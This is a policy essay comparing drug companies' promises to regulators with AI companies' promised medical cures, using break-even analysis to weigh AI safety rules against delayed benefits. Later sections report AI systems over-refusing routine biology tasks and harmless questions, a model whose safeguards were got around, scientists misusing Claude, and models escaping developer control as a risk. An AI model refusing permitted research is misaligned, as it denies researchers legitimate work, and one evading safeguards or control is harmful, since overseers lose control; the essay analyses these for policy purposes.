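GAO also found that companies had withdrawn 5.34% of the drugs approved from 1997 to 2000 over safety problems, compared with 1.56% of those approved from 1993 to 1996. The FDA objected that a handful of withdrawals could swing such figures, and it was largely right, since the rates for the eight years before and after the law were 3.10% and 3.47%. In *GAO Report Backs Link Between Drug User Fees and Higher Rate* (2002), Peter Lurie of Public Citizen cited a survey in which FDA reviewers said they had opposed 27 drugs approved over the previous three years. Managers sometimes have good reasons to overrule a reviewer, but 27 drugs in three years is a lot.

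In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues published a sharper test in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. If the deadline was making reviewers rush, the first group should have had more problems later. In the original figures, 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline later received a severe safety warning or left the market, compared with 3% of the others.

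The FDA disputed this at once. Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug evaluation, called the deadlines "guidelines" and said the "FDA won't approve a drug if we're not ready", according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Her colleague Douglas Throckmorton said the agency could not reproduce the numbers. He also said it approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter had counted only 88 of 314 drugs in that group, so the two sides disagreed about which drugs belonged in it.

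That July, Carpenter admitted missing four or five severe warnings but accused the FDA of missing many itself. His corrected rates of severe warnings were 15% for drugs approved soon before deadlines and 5% for the comparison group, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The higher rate amounts to about 13 of 88 drugs, compared with four or five at the lower rate. That difference is roughly nine drugs over 13 years, so a few missed warnings could matter a lot.

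Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues studied the question again with more data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012). They showed that the deadlines changed when the FDA made decisions. After 1992, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. The chance dropped steeply after the deadline, since a late drug no longer counted toward the FDA's target. For 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, they estimated that approval within two months of a deadline roughly tripled the odds of a severe new warning and raised the odds of a safety withdrawal nearly sevenfold.

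FDA economists replied again in *Time Enough for Safety*. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli wrote that this data set contained clear errors and that Carpenter's group had left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting for both, they found no robust or statistically significant link.

One alternative explanation is that reviewers take longer over difficult drugs, so risky drugs are more likely to reach the deadline. This is a serious objection, but later evidence weakens it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) reports that regulators in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea approve a burst of drugs in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved at those times later show more harmful effects, even in comparisons that account for the disease and the year. A difficult drug is no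 more likely than an easy one to reach final review in the week before a holiday. Companies may time their applications, though, so this evidence isn't conclusive either.

Rushing reviews seems likely to affect safety, but nobody has established by how much. Carpenter proposed relying more on extra reviewers and less on deadlines, which he thought would be as fast without the added risk, according to Psychiatric Times. The companies' fees would still have paid for the reviewers.

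### Approval first, proof later

The FDA began accelerated approval in 1992, amid efforts to get HIV drugs to patients sooner. The company first runs a trial that measures a surrogate endpoint, such as a laboratory result or a tumor's size on a scan. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) quotes the FDA's definition of a surrogate as a measure that is "reasonably likely to predict" a benefit to the patient but is not itself a benefit. If the result is good enough, the FDA approves the drug and agrees on a timetable with the company for a confirmatory trial, which tests whether patients live longer or better. The company sells the drug while that trial runs. Afterwards, the FDA can grant regular approval or withdraw the drug.

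Accelerated approval is an unusually clear pairing of a benefit promise and a safety pledge. Patients with serious illnesses get a drug early, and the company promises to prove that it works. Patients did get drugs about three years earlier, according to Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025).

Companies were much worse at keeping the pledge. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, reviewed the program's first three decades. The FDA had granted 278 accelerated approvals by the end of 2021, and 104 still had unfinished confirmatory trials. Of these, 35 were past their original completion dates, four of them by five to nearly 12 years.

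Many of the unfinished trials were not yet due, because the FDA had granted 70 of the 278 approvals in 2020 and 2021, according to BioPharma Dive. Anjali Deshmukh and colleagues therefore looked at every trial's due date, including trials that had since finished. Eglovitch (2023) reports in *Study* that 54% of 177 trials for approvals granted between 2012 and mid-2021 missed their due dates. Among trials for diseases other than cancer, 93% did.

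Companies had reasons to be slow in finishing trials. Patients hesitate to join a trial in which they might get a placebo if their doctor can already prescribe the drug, and a company whose drug might fail the trial keeps earning money from it until the trial ends. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programs, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on 18 drugs whose trials were late, or about $250 million per drug per year. Deshmukh and colleagues concluded that companies faced few consequences for delay.

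### How many of the cancer drugs worked

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, *JAMA*, 2024) examined what happened after 129 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2023, each for one use of one drug. Of these, 46 could be followed for more than five years.

| Outcome for the 46 approvals | Number | Share |
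|---|---|---|
| Shown to lengthen or improve life | 20 | 43% |
| Converted to regular approval | 29 | 63% |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 22% |
| Still undecided after a median of 6.3 years | 7 | 15% |

The FDA therefore gave regular approval to at least nine uses for which nobody had shown that patients lived longer or better. The seven undecided cases could still change the count. According to OncLive's *In 5-Year Span of FDA Accelerated Approvals in Cancer*, the researchers filled gaps with whatever survival and quality-of-life data the companies had published, which may have made the drugs look better than they were.

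Defenders of the program describe the same kind of record as a success. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* reports that the benefit "is confirmed in a vast majority of cases" and that conversion to regular approval takes a median of 3.2 years. But it counts conversion as confirmation, and the FDA may convert a drug's approval because the drug delayed tumor growth. Whether slower growth is a benefit depends on the patient, since it can mean months with fewer symptoms or the same length of life with more side effects. Survival is also harder to prove once patients in the comparison group start taking the new drug. Even so, a company that promises longer life should have to show it, and in many cases the FDA did not require that.

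*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimates what patients gained by getting the drugs sooner. About 179,000 people on Medicare received cancer drugs through 90 accelerated approvals granted between 2012 and 2020. By 2022 they had gained an estimated 76,164 years of life, an average of about five months each.

The gains were uneven. Fewer than half of the patients took a drug that lengthened life, and those who did gained about 11 months each. Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68% of the total gain. Seventeen percent of patients took a drug for a use that later lost its approval. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. The cost per year gained ranged from about $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer.

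Critics who cite the failures and companies that cite the lung cancer drugs are both accurate. The three big successes probably justify the program, but they don't justify letting the other companies finish their trials late, because prompt trials would have kept the successes and removed the failures sooner.

### Aducanumab

In June 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by the American company Biogen. The surrogate was amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. The drug removed amyloid, but scientists disagreed about whether this slowed the disease, and the FDA's advisory panel had voted against approval. Panel members resigned, and one said he did not want to join in a "sham process", according to AJMC (2025).

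Biogen's confirmatory trial of aducanumab was due to finish in October 2026, more than five years after the approval, as Managed Healthcare Executive's *OIG* reports. Although the regulator had approved the drug, Medicare offered only limited coverage because nobody had shown a benefit. Other drugs also became available, and in January 2024 Biogen dropped aducanumab and ended the trial early.

The aducanumab case prompted investigations by Congress and the inspector general. In January 2025 the inspector general reported procedural irregularities in three of 24 sampled approvals, but no misconduct or systemic failure, according to BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025). Aducanumab was therefore an extreme case, though the late trials were ordinary.

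Congress strengthened the rules in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, because recruiting patients afterwards is difficult. Companies must report their progress every six months. The FDA also has a faster way to withdraw a drug that fails. It set out the steps in guidance two years later, as *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* describes.

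The confirmatory trial for Leqembi, another Alzheimer's drug from Biogen and its Japanese partner Eisai, had already finished when the drug received accelerated approval in January 2023, so it could get regular approval six months later. In June 2026 a drug for sarcoma and lymphoma left the market after a safety problem appeared in its confirmatory trial, according to IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026). These are only two cases, and it is too early to know whether the law has made trials generally more punctual.

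### Price limits and the drugs that never appear

Drug companies say price limits will deprive patients of future medicines because high American prices pay for research. When Congress added drug coverage to Medicare in 2003, it barred the program from negotiating prices, and companies defended that rule for nearly 20 years. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 required the health department to negotiate prices for some of Medicare's best-selling drugs and made companies repay Medicare when they raise prices faster than inflation.

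The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the effects of bills for Congress, also expects the law to reduce the number of new drugs, as the companies do, but only slightly. CBO (2023) estimated that the law would lead to 13 fewer new drugs over 30 years, out of about 1,300, or 1%. The effect is small because CBO expects the law to cut worldwide revenue from new drugs by only 1% to 3%. Companies can adjust the prices of future drugs, and the negotiated price applies only to Medicare and only after a drug has been on sale for about a decade.

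CBO expected larger losses from H.R. 3, an earlier and harsher House bill. It estimated that the bill would cut revenue by 19% and lead to about eight fewer drugs in its first decade, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *CBO Updates Model for Assessing Policy Changes on Drug Innovation*, and almost 60 fewer over 30 years, according to Endpoints News' *CBO warns of almost 60 fewer new drugs over three decades*.

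The industry preferred far larger estimates. Tomas Philipson, a University of Chicago economist who also worked on Berndt's study of user fees, estimated with a colleague in 2021 that the House version of the negotiation law would result in 135 fewer new drugs by 2039. The Hill reported that CBO expected the same package to result in one fewer drug in the first decade, four fewer in the second and five fewer in the third. CBO's total by the early 2040s would therefore be about five.

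Much of the gap comes from the assumed loss of revenue. Philipson put it at 12% and expected companies to cut research by 18.5%, with the number of new drugs falling roughly in proportion. Using CBO's revenue loss of 1% to 3% in the same calculation reduces his estimate from 135 lost drugs to between 11 and 34. Most of the remaining difference comes from timing. CBO assumes that companies will finish most of the trials they have already paid for, so it expects the losses to come late.

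In *Investors and executives urge the Congressional Budget Office to adopt changes*, investors and drug executives make a better criticism of CBO, arguing that investors care about profit, not revenue. If a company spends $70 to develop, make and sell drugs that bring in $100, losing $3 of sales cuts its profit by 10%. That is a fair point, and a model built on revenue could miss it. But another of their principles, that investors discount future profits, weakens their case because the law mostly reduces sales that are a decade away. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a dollar of sales ten years after launch is worth 39 cents at launch.

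The law subjects small molecules, which include most pills, to negotiated prices after nine years on the market, and biologics, such as antibodies, after 13. In the letter, the investors also say the law has "essentially eliminated incentives" for the earliest funding of small molecules aimed at diseases of aging. This claim can be checked. If they are right, early money should have moved from small molecules to biologics since 2022, and more sharply for diseases that mostly affect people on Medicare.

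CBO looked for a broader effect and didn't find one. As of late 2023, the share of venture capital going to drug companies had risen both around the time the law passed and afterwards. But CBO measured the share of all investment and didn't separate out early-stage projects or small molecules, so its result doesn't refute the investors' claims. Counting drug approvals won't settle the question soon either, because CBO expects the law to reduce them very little in the first decade.

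In July 2026 CBO reported that negotiation and the inflation repayments had saved Medicare less than it first estimated. If companies are losing less revenue than CBO expected, its model implies that they will also drop fewer drugs. Citizens Against Government Waste, an advocacy group that opposes the law, drew a different conclusion in *CBO Confirms IRA Drug Negotiations Raised Costs for Taxpayers*, which repeated that price controls stifle "new cures and treatments". The title is wrong about CBO's report. Negotiation saved money, but costs rose because Congress had also capped what patients pay for drugs and patients were using more of them.

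The number of drugs lost is also a poor measure of the health lost. Naci's group found that three of 90 approvals accounted for two thirds of the years of life gained. Losing 13 drugs might therefore harm patients hardly at all or a great deal, depending on which 13. Companies would presumably drop the least promising projects first, but it is hard to judge which those are before phase 2.

### The best case for the companies

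The companies' argument for speed is much stronger than their estimates of lost drugs. Since the 1970s, critics have complained of a "drug lag", in which Americans waited for medicines that Europeans could already buy. Members of Congress took this seriously enough to ask for a comparison of American and British approval times, which appears in GAO's *FDA Review Time for Drugs*.

Berndt and colleagues describe why a regulator such as the FDA might be too slow. If it approves a bad drug, the victims are identifiable and Congress may hold hearings. If it holds back a good drug, patients die of the disease they already had, and few people blame the agency. Even conscientious officials who want to avoid blame will therefore tend to be overcautious.

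Delaying a drug's approval by months can do a lot of harm. Suppose a drug gives patients 10,000 extra years of life each year it is on sale. Approving it six months earlier, roughly what the user fee law achieved, gives them 5,000 more. Across hundreds of drugs, such gains could easily outweigh the harm from the nine or so extra drugs with severe safety problems in Carpenter's figures. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm overall, although they also link the safety problems to tens of thousands of additional hospitalizations, adverse reactions and deaths. Nobody has convincingly calculated the net effect.

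Some delay also seems to bring no benefit. Tabarrok's *An FDA Report Card* compared 12 FDA divisions across nearly 200 products and found wide differences in speed. Some diseases are harder to judge than others, but a slower division isn't necessarily more careful.

The patients' own demands are the strongest evidence that drug companies didn't invent the call for faster approval. In October 1988, AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. They expected to die before the usual trials finished, so they preferred an unproven drug to a proven one that came too late. The companies would profit from faster approval, but the patients asking for it were willing to take the risk themselves.

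This argument is weaker for patients who already have a good treatment. It supports approving drugs quickly more than it supports taking a long time to prove they work, because a patient with HIV in 1988 would also have wanted to know as soon as possible which drugs worked.

### What made a promise enforceable

The user fee bargain worked as designed because each side could measure what the other gave. Companies paid the fee when they applied, so the FDA did not have to trust them to pay. The FDA had a deadline for each drug, and if it missed too many, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars that paid its reviewers. That penalty was strong enough that approvals bunched just before the deadlines, which may have been its main fault.

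Congress also set the law to expire every five years, so it had to reconsider the terms each time. When it renewed the program in 2002, it let the FDA spend fees on monitoring approved drugs for harm, which the first two versions of the law had not allowed. The FDA planned to spend about $71 million on this over five years. If the program had been permanent, the companies would have had little reason to accept the change.

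Accelerated approval came with a named trial and a deadline from the beginning, but companies rarely faced penalties for missing the deadline. The 2022 law improved this mainly by changing when trials start. A company that has to start its trial before it can sell the drug loses money by delaying, whereas under the old practice it often gained. The threat of withdrawal also matters more now that the FDA can withdraw approval faster.

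The promise drug companies made in return for free pricing came with no trial, deadline or penalty. No company committed to developing a particular drug if Congress left prices alone, so nobody could accuse a company of failing to deliver one. In 2025 Congress exempted more rare-disease drugs from Medicare price negotiation, after companies and the Trump administration argued that this would encourage investment. Fierce Healthcare's *Expanded price negotiation exemption for orphan drugs to cost Medicare $8.8B* reports that CBO put the cost to Medicare at $8.8 billion over ten years. Congress could have made the exemption expire if the number of new rare-disease trials didn't rise.

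A target date alone does little to hold a company to its promise. Isomorphic Labs missed the date Hassabis had set for its first trials, but he had made no bargain with a regulator, so there was no concession to withdraw. Investors still gave the company more money a few months later.

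## What a promised benefit can and cannot show about a proposed rule

Drug companies that opposed price limits argued about how many drugs the limits would keep from being developed, but opponents of AI rules often don't address how much benefit a rule would prevent. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the technology industry, disputes their reasoning, which it summarizes as the claim that if superintelligent AI can cure cancer, anyone who wants to slow it down "is essentially letting people die".

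A promised benefit doesn't by itself show that a proposed rule is a bad one. AI might cure cancer, and a rule that requires two months of testing might delay the cure by two months, by a day or not at all. An official should weigh the rule against only the part of the benefit that it would delay or prevent, which may be a tiny fraction of the whole.

How long a rule delays a promised benefit depends partly on pass-through, the share of a delay in AI development that becomes a delay in the benefit. If holding back a frontier model for 60 days makes a cure arrive 60 days later, pass-through is 100%. If the cure arrives 6 days later, it is 10%.

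### A worked example

Suppose a cure would save 100,000 lives a year, or about 274 a day, and a rule delays frontier models by 60 days. All the inputs in this example are illustrative. If 10% of the delay passes through to the cure, the cure comes 6 days later and about 1,640 lives would be lost.

If the rule guards against a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people, it must lower the probability of that catastrophe enough to prevent as many expected deaths as the delay causes. That reduction is 1,640 divided by 10 million, or about 0.016 percentage points (one chance in 6,100). At full pass-through, the delay causes about 16,400 deaths, and the rule must lower the probability by about 0.16 points.

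When an agency can't put a number on a rule's benefits, the White House budget office recommends break-even analysis, which works out how large the benefits would have to be to justify the rule's costs. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) applies this method to a one-year pause in all science. Under the paper's assumptions, the pause would be justified only if the dangerous technologies that science leads to raised everyone's annual risk of death by more than about 0.2 percentage points.

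The method requires judging only whether the rule lowers the probability of the catastrophe by more than the threshold, not how likely the catastrophe is. This is still hard, because nobody can measure a change of 0.016 points. But some rules are easy to judge. If a company has to test its model but may release it whatever the result, the rule may prevent almost nothing, and then it would not justify losing even 1,640 lives.

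| Change to the example | Lives lost to the delay | Fall in probability needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None (10% pass-through) | 1,640 | 0.016 points |
| Full pass-through | 16,400 | 0.16 points |
| The catastrophe kills 1 million | 1,640 | 0.16 points |
| The rule delays five models in a row, and the delays add up | 8,200 | 0.08 points |
| AI would prevent every death in the world, 170,000 a day | 1 million | 10 points |
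| AI would prevent every death, and the catastrophe kills all 8 billion people | 1 million | 0.013 points |

The answer changes in proportion to each input, so it depends most on the inputs people disagree about most. The length of the delay is usually the least controversial, while estimates of the benefit, the harm and the pass-through can each differ by a factor of ten or more.

An official who accepts the largest promised benefit but assumes only a moderate catastrophe will conclude that almost no rule is worthwhile. If the official also accepts the largest danger, the threshold for justifying a rule falls back to about where it started. Altman and Amodei have both spoken of ending disease and of threats to human survival, so neither can fairly cite only the benefit when arguing about a rule.

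The example also assumes that the rule only delays the cure. If a company abandoned the research because of the rule and nobody else took it up, the loss would be 100,000 lives every year.

### How much of a delay reaches patients

Long clinical trials do not by themselves lower pass-through. If a frontier model finds a drug and ten years of trials follow, a 60-day delay to the model delays the drug by 60 days. Long trials do limit how much time AI can save overall, but that is a separate matter. Pass-through falls below 100% only when some of the delay is made up later, for instance because the drug would have spent those 60 days waiting for something else anyway.

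Many scientists already have a growing backlog of untested ideas, and drug development has delays between trials. Teslo adds in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that AI needs data from people to predict what will work in people, and that only trials produce such data. If a model needs trial results to design a better drug, releasing the model 60 days later may not delay the drug.

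Teslo, who co-founded a project to make trials faster, was responding to Amodei's expectation, repeated in an interview, of one-year trials. Her best example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Researchers have an unusually good animal test for it, and 83.7% of phase 3 trials succeed, compared with about 57.8% across all diseases. Yet only two drugs remain in late-stage development. To show that a drug prevents fractures, a company typically has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, which costs $500 million to $1 billion. For such a disease, pass-through is probably close to zero because the obstacle is funding the trial. It could be much higher for a cancer drug that shrinks tumors within weeks.

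In the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, the physician Emilia Javorsky takes a view close to that of Koller, the founder of insitro. She names bad incentives as well as poor data as obstacles to cures.

Pass-through may also be low because scientists can use another model in the meantime, but this should worry supporters of a rule. If a biologist can switch to an equally good model, so can someone who wants to make a weapon, and the rule then causes few deaths because it does very little. An official can't assume both that substitutes make the delay harmless and that the rule greatly reduces the danger. Waiting for trials, by contrast, makes a delay less harmful without weakening the protection.

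One real delay came in June 2026, when the government restricted Claude Fable 5 after finding a way around its safety measures, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic launches Claude Science for pharma researchers*. The delay must have had almost no effect on drug research, because Anthropic had launched the model with nearly all biology questions blocked.

### Can medicine do without the most dangerous systems?

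Companies often say they can't separate the benefits of AI from its risks. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the danger as misuse of "the same capabilities" that make AI promising for scientists. If so, any rule that restricts the dangerous capabilities also restricts the medical ones.

The obvious alternative is specialized software, which produced most of the AI-designed drugs now in trials and would not be affected by a rule on frontier models. But general models have begun to do the same work, as OpenAI found when GPT-6 designed proteins. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a general model that beat all earlier ones on three of four tests of biological knowledge and could run protein-design software by itself.

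Specialized products are also becoming more like general ones. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a frontier reasoning model adapted for chemistry, protein engineering and genomics. OpenAI gives it only to organizations that do legitimate research with a public benefit, have controls against misuse and limit who can use it. The program started with American customers and opened to the rest of the world in September. GPT‑Rosalind is safer than an ordinary chatbot with the same knowledge mostly because fewer people can use it.

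Controlled access of this kind is the best available answer to the inseparability claim, but only for some dangers. It can keep a weapon-maker away from a model that a cancer researcher uses, but it does nothing to stop a model from escaping its developer's control or a thief from copying the weights. A rule that limits public release could therefore have little effect on medicine if vetted scientists get access quickly, while a rule that stops a model from being trained would delay everyone who was going to use it.

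Anthropic's handling of Fable 5 is a useful test because nobody forced the company to block biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model can outperform experts on some complex tasks and could give real help to someone making a weapon. The company therefore sent nearly all biology questions to a weaker model, Opus 5, and released Fable 5 for everything else. Waiting for better filters would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months.

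On 7 August, at least eight weeks after the launch, Anthropic updated the filters, which cut diverted biology questions by about 85%. Ordinary health questions now got through, but the company wrote that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology or drug development. Anthropic was setting up a program with the US government to give life scientists access to its Mythos-class models, and it reported that month that the first participants had enrolled.

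Anthropic chose to keep its most capable public model from drug researchers for about as long as the rule in the worked example would. That was probably the right choice. But a company that accepts such a delay from its own safety team can't treat a similar delay from a government as obviously intolerable.

Safeguards do hinder legitimate research. Wintermute and 15 colleagues (2026) gave AI systems 61 routine tasks adapted from published biology and 46 fictional ones that concealed a hazard. Across 16 setups, the systems refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Many refused routine tasks at least as often as hazardous ones. Most refusals came from filters that acted before the model started reasoning about the task.

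*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) reports a much smaller test by its author and a colleague, a molecular biologist. They asked several models how a soap-like chemical breaks open human cells in patient samples, a step that makes it easier to find the DNA of microbes. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. A free-to-download model from DeepSeek gave an answer that the biologist graded at 85%, at a cost of five cents. One question proves little about the models, but it illustrates the substitution problem well, since anyone Claude refused could get a mostly correct answer from the DeepSeek model.

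The filters can refuse fewer harmless questions without letting more hazardous ones through. SecureBio regularly asks models 542 questions written by experts, some hazardous and some harmless or close to the line. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) found that Opus 5.5 answered 37% of the harmless ones on 29 October and 57% a week later, while still refusing about 99% of the hazardous ones. Much of the burden on science therefore comes from imprecise filters, which companies can improve, though refusing 43% of harmless questions is still a lot.

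Vetting also has problems. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, an academic complained that vetting favors selected institutions and shuts out ordinary researchers in Brazil and elsewhere. A scientific career also doesn't guarantee good intentions. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons.

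If the ability to cure diseases is inseparable from the dangerous abilities, evidence that a model is getting close to curing diseases is also evidence that it is getting close to being dangerous. A company's promise of imminent cures is then a reason to start testing now.

### The case for the pairing

The best argument for the pairing is that people also die when beneficial technology is delayed, and that someone who takes both the danger and the benefit seriously ought to mention both. Amodei's father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to about 95% within three or four years, according to Fortune (2025). Amodei told Big Technology that this was why he got angry when people called him a doomer for supporting export controls and safeguards. "I understand the benefit of this technology," he said. A person can sincerely believe in both the danger and the benefit without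 contradiction.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most rigorous version of the argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that they would have about 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it would then raise life expectancy if the chance of killing everyone, x, satisfies (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any risk below 97%.

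Almost all of this result comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same formula would give a limit of 33%.

Other models give very different limits on acceptable risk. The Stanford economist Charles Jones told SIEPR, the university's economic policy institute, that cutting mortality in half raises the existential risk people should accept "from 4 percent to 25 percent or even more". Extra income matters less as people get richer, but extra years of life keep their value, so promised medical benefits justify more risk than any promised growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts the limit at 0.28% in one scenario, about 350 times lower than Bostrom's. Officials shouldn't rely on any single figure from this literature.

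Bostrom's argument is about whether and when to launch superintelligence, and it doesn't count against a short testing rule. When he assumes that safety improves over time, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, because researchers learn fastest once they have the real system to study. He also sees value in tests if decision-makers are willing to act on the results, though he warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good. He concedes that systems just short of superintelligence probably won't cut death rates quickly, since new treatments still need trials and time to spread around the world. A company that cites his figure of 170,000 daily deaths to oppose a 60-day test of its next model leaves out his conclusion.

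### The case against it

The company making the promise will profit if officials believe it, which is a good reason to ask for the figures behind it. The promise may still be true, and patients would benefit too. An undated benefit can't be included in the calculation, because nobody can work out what would be lost in a 60-day delay without some idea of which research depends on the model.

The danger falls on people who have no say. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) therefore rejects the comparison with a new drug's side effects, since a patient takes the drug's risk alone and AI's risk is global. Its standard, a risk of extinction below something like 0.001% per century, is too strict for any developer to show that it had met it. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom and Amodei, thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds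 superintelligence. He also objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today and leaves out everyone whose birth an extinction would prevent. Bostrom says he set future generations aside for later work, but including them would make the case for patience much stronger.

Consent is a harder standard to apply than it looks, since sick people haven't agreed to wait either. Consent matters most for irreversible decisions. A catastrophe can't be undone, while people can make up at least part of a 60-day delay to a model by speeding up later.

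Finally, a benefit is not evidence of safety. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* makes this point about a particle collider that some people feared might destroy the Earth. The value of the physics might justify taking a risk, but it could not show that the risk was negligible. Similarly, a company that responds to a question about biological weapons by talking about cancer has not answered the question.

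### What to ask

Answering four questions would supply most of what is missing from these arguments. People who propose a rule should have to answer the same questions about the harm they want to prevent.

- By when? Amodei's "less than a decade" is an answer, and Altman's 2023 hope of one day helping to cure cancer is not. A company should also name an earlier result that officials can look for, such as more drugs passing phase 2 by a particular year.
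- By what measure? Nobody can say when a disease has become a relic of the past. Deaths per year from that disease would do, and the company should choose the measure in advance, as drug companies do before a trial.
- How does this rule affect it? The company should name the research that would have to wait, say for how long, and explain why existing models or vetted access couldn't cover the gap. If it can't, it is assuming full pass-through. Officials can also ask how long its own filters have kept the same research waiting.
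- Who pays if it fails? If the benefit doesn't arrive, the exemption or subsidy could expire, as the drug user fee law does every five years unless Congress renews it. If the catastrophe arrives, no company could compensate the families of 10 million people, so officials need to know before they drop a rule what liability the company accepts and what insurance it carries.
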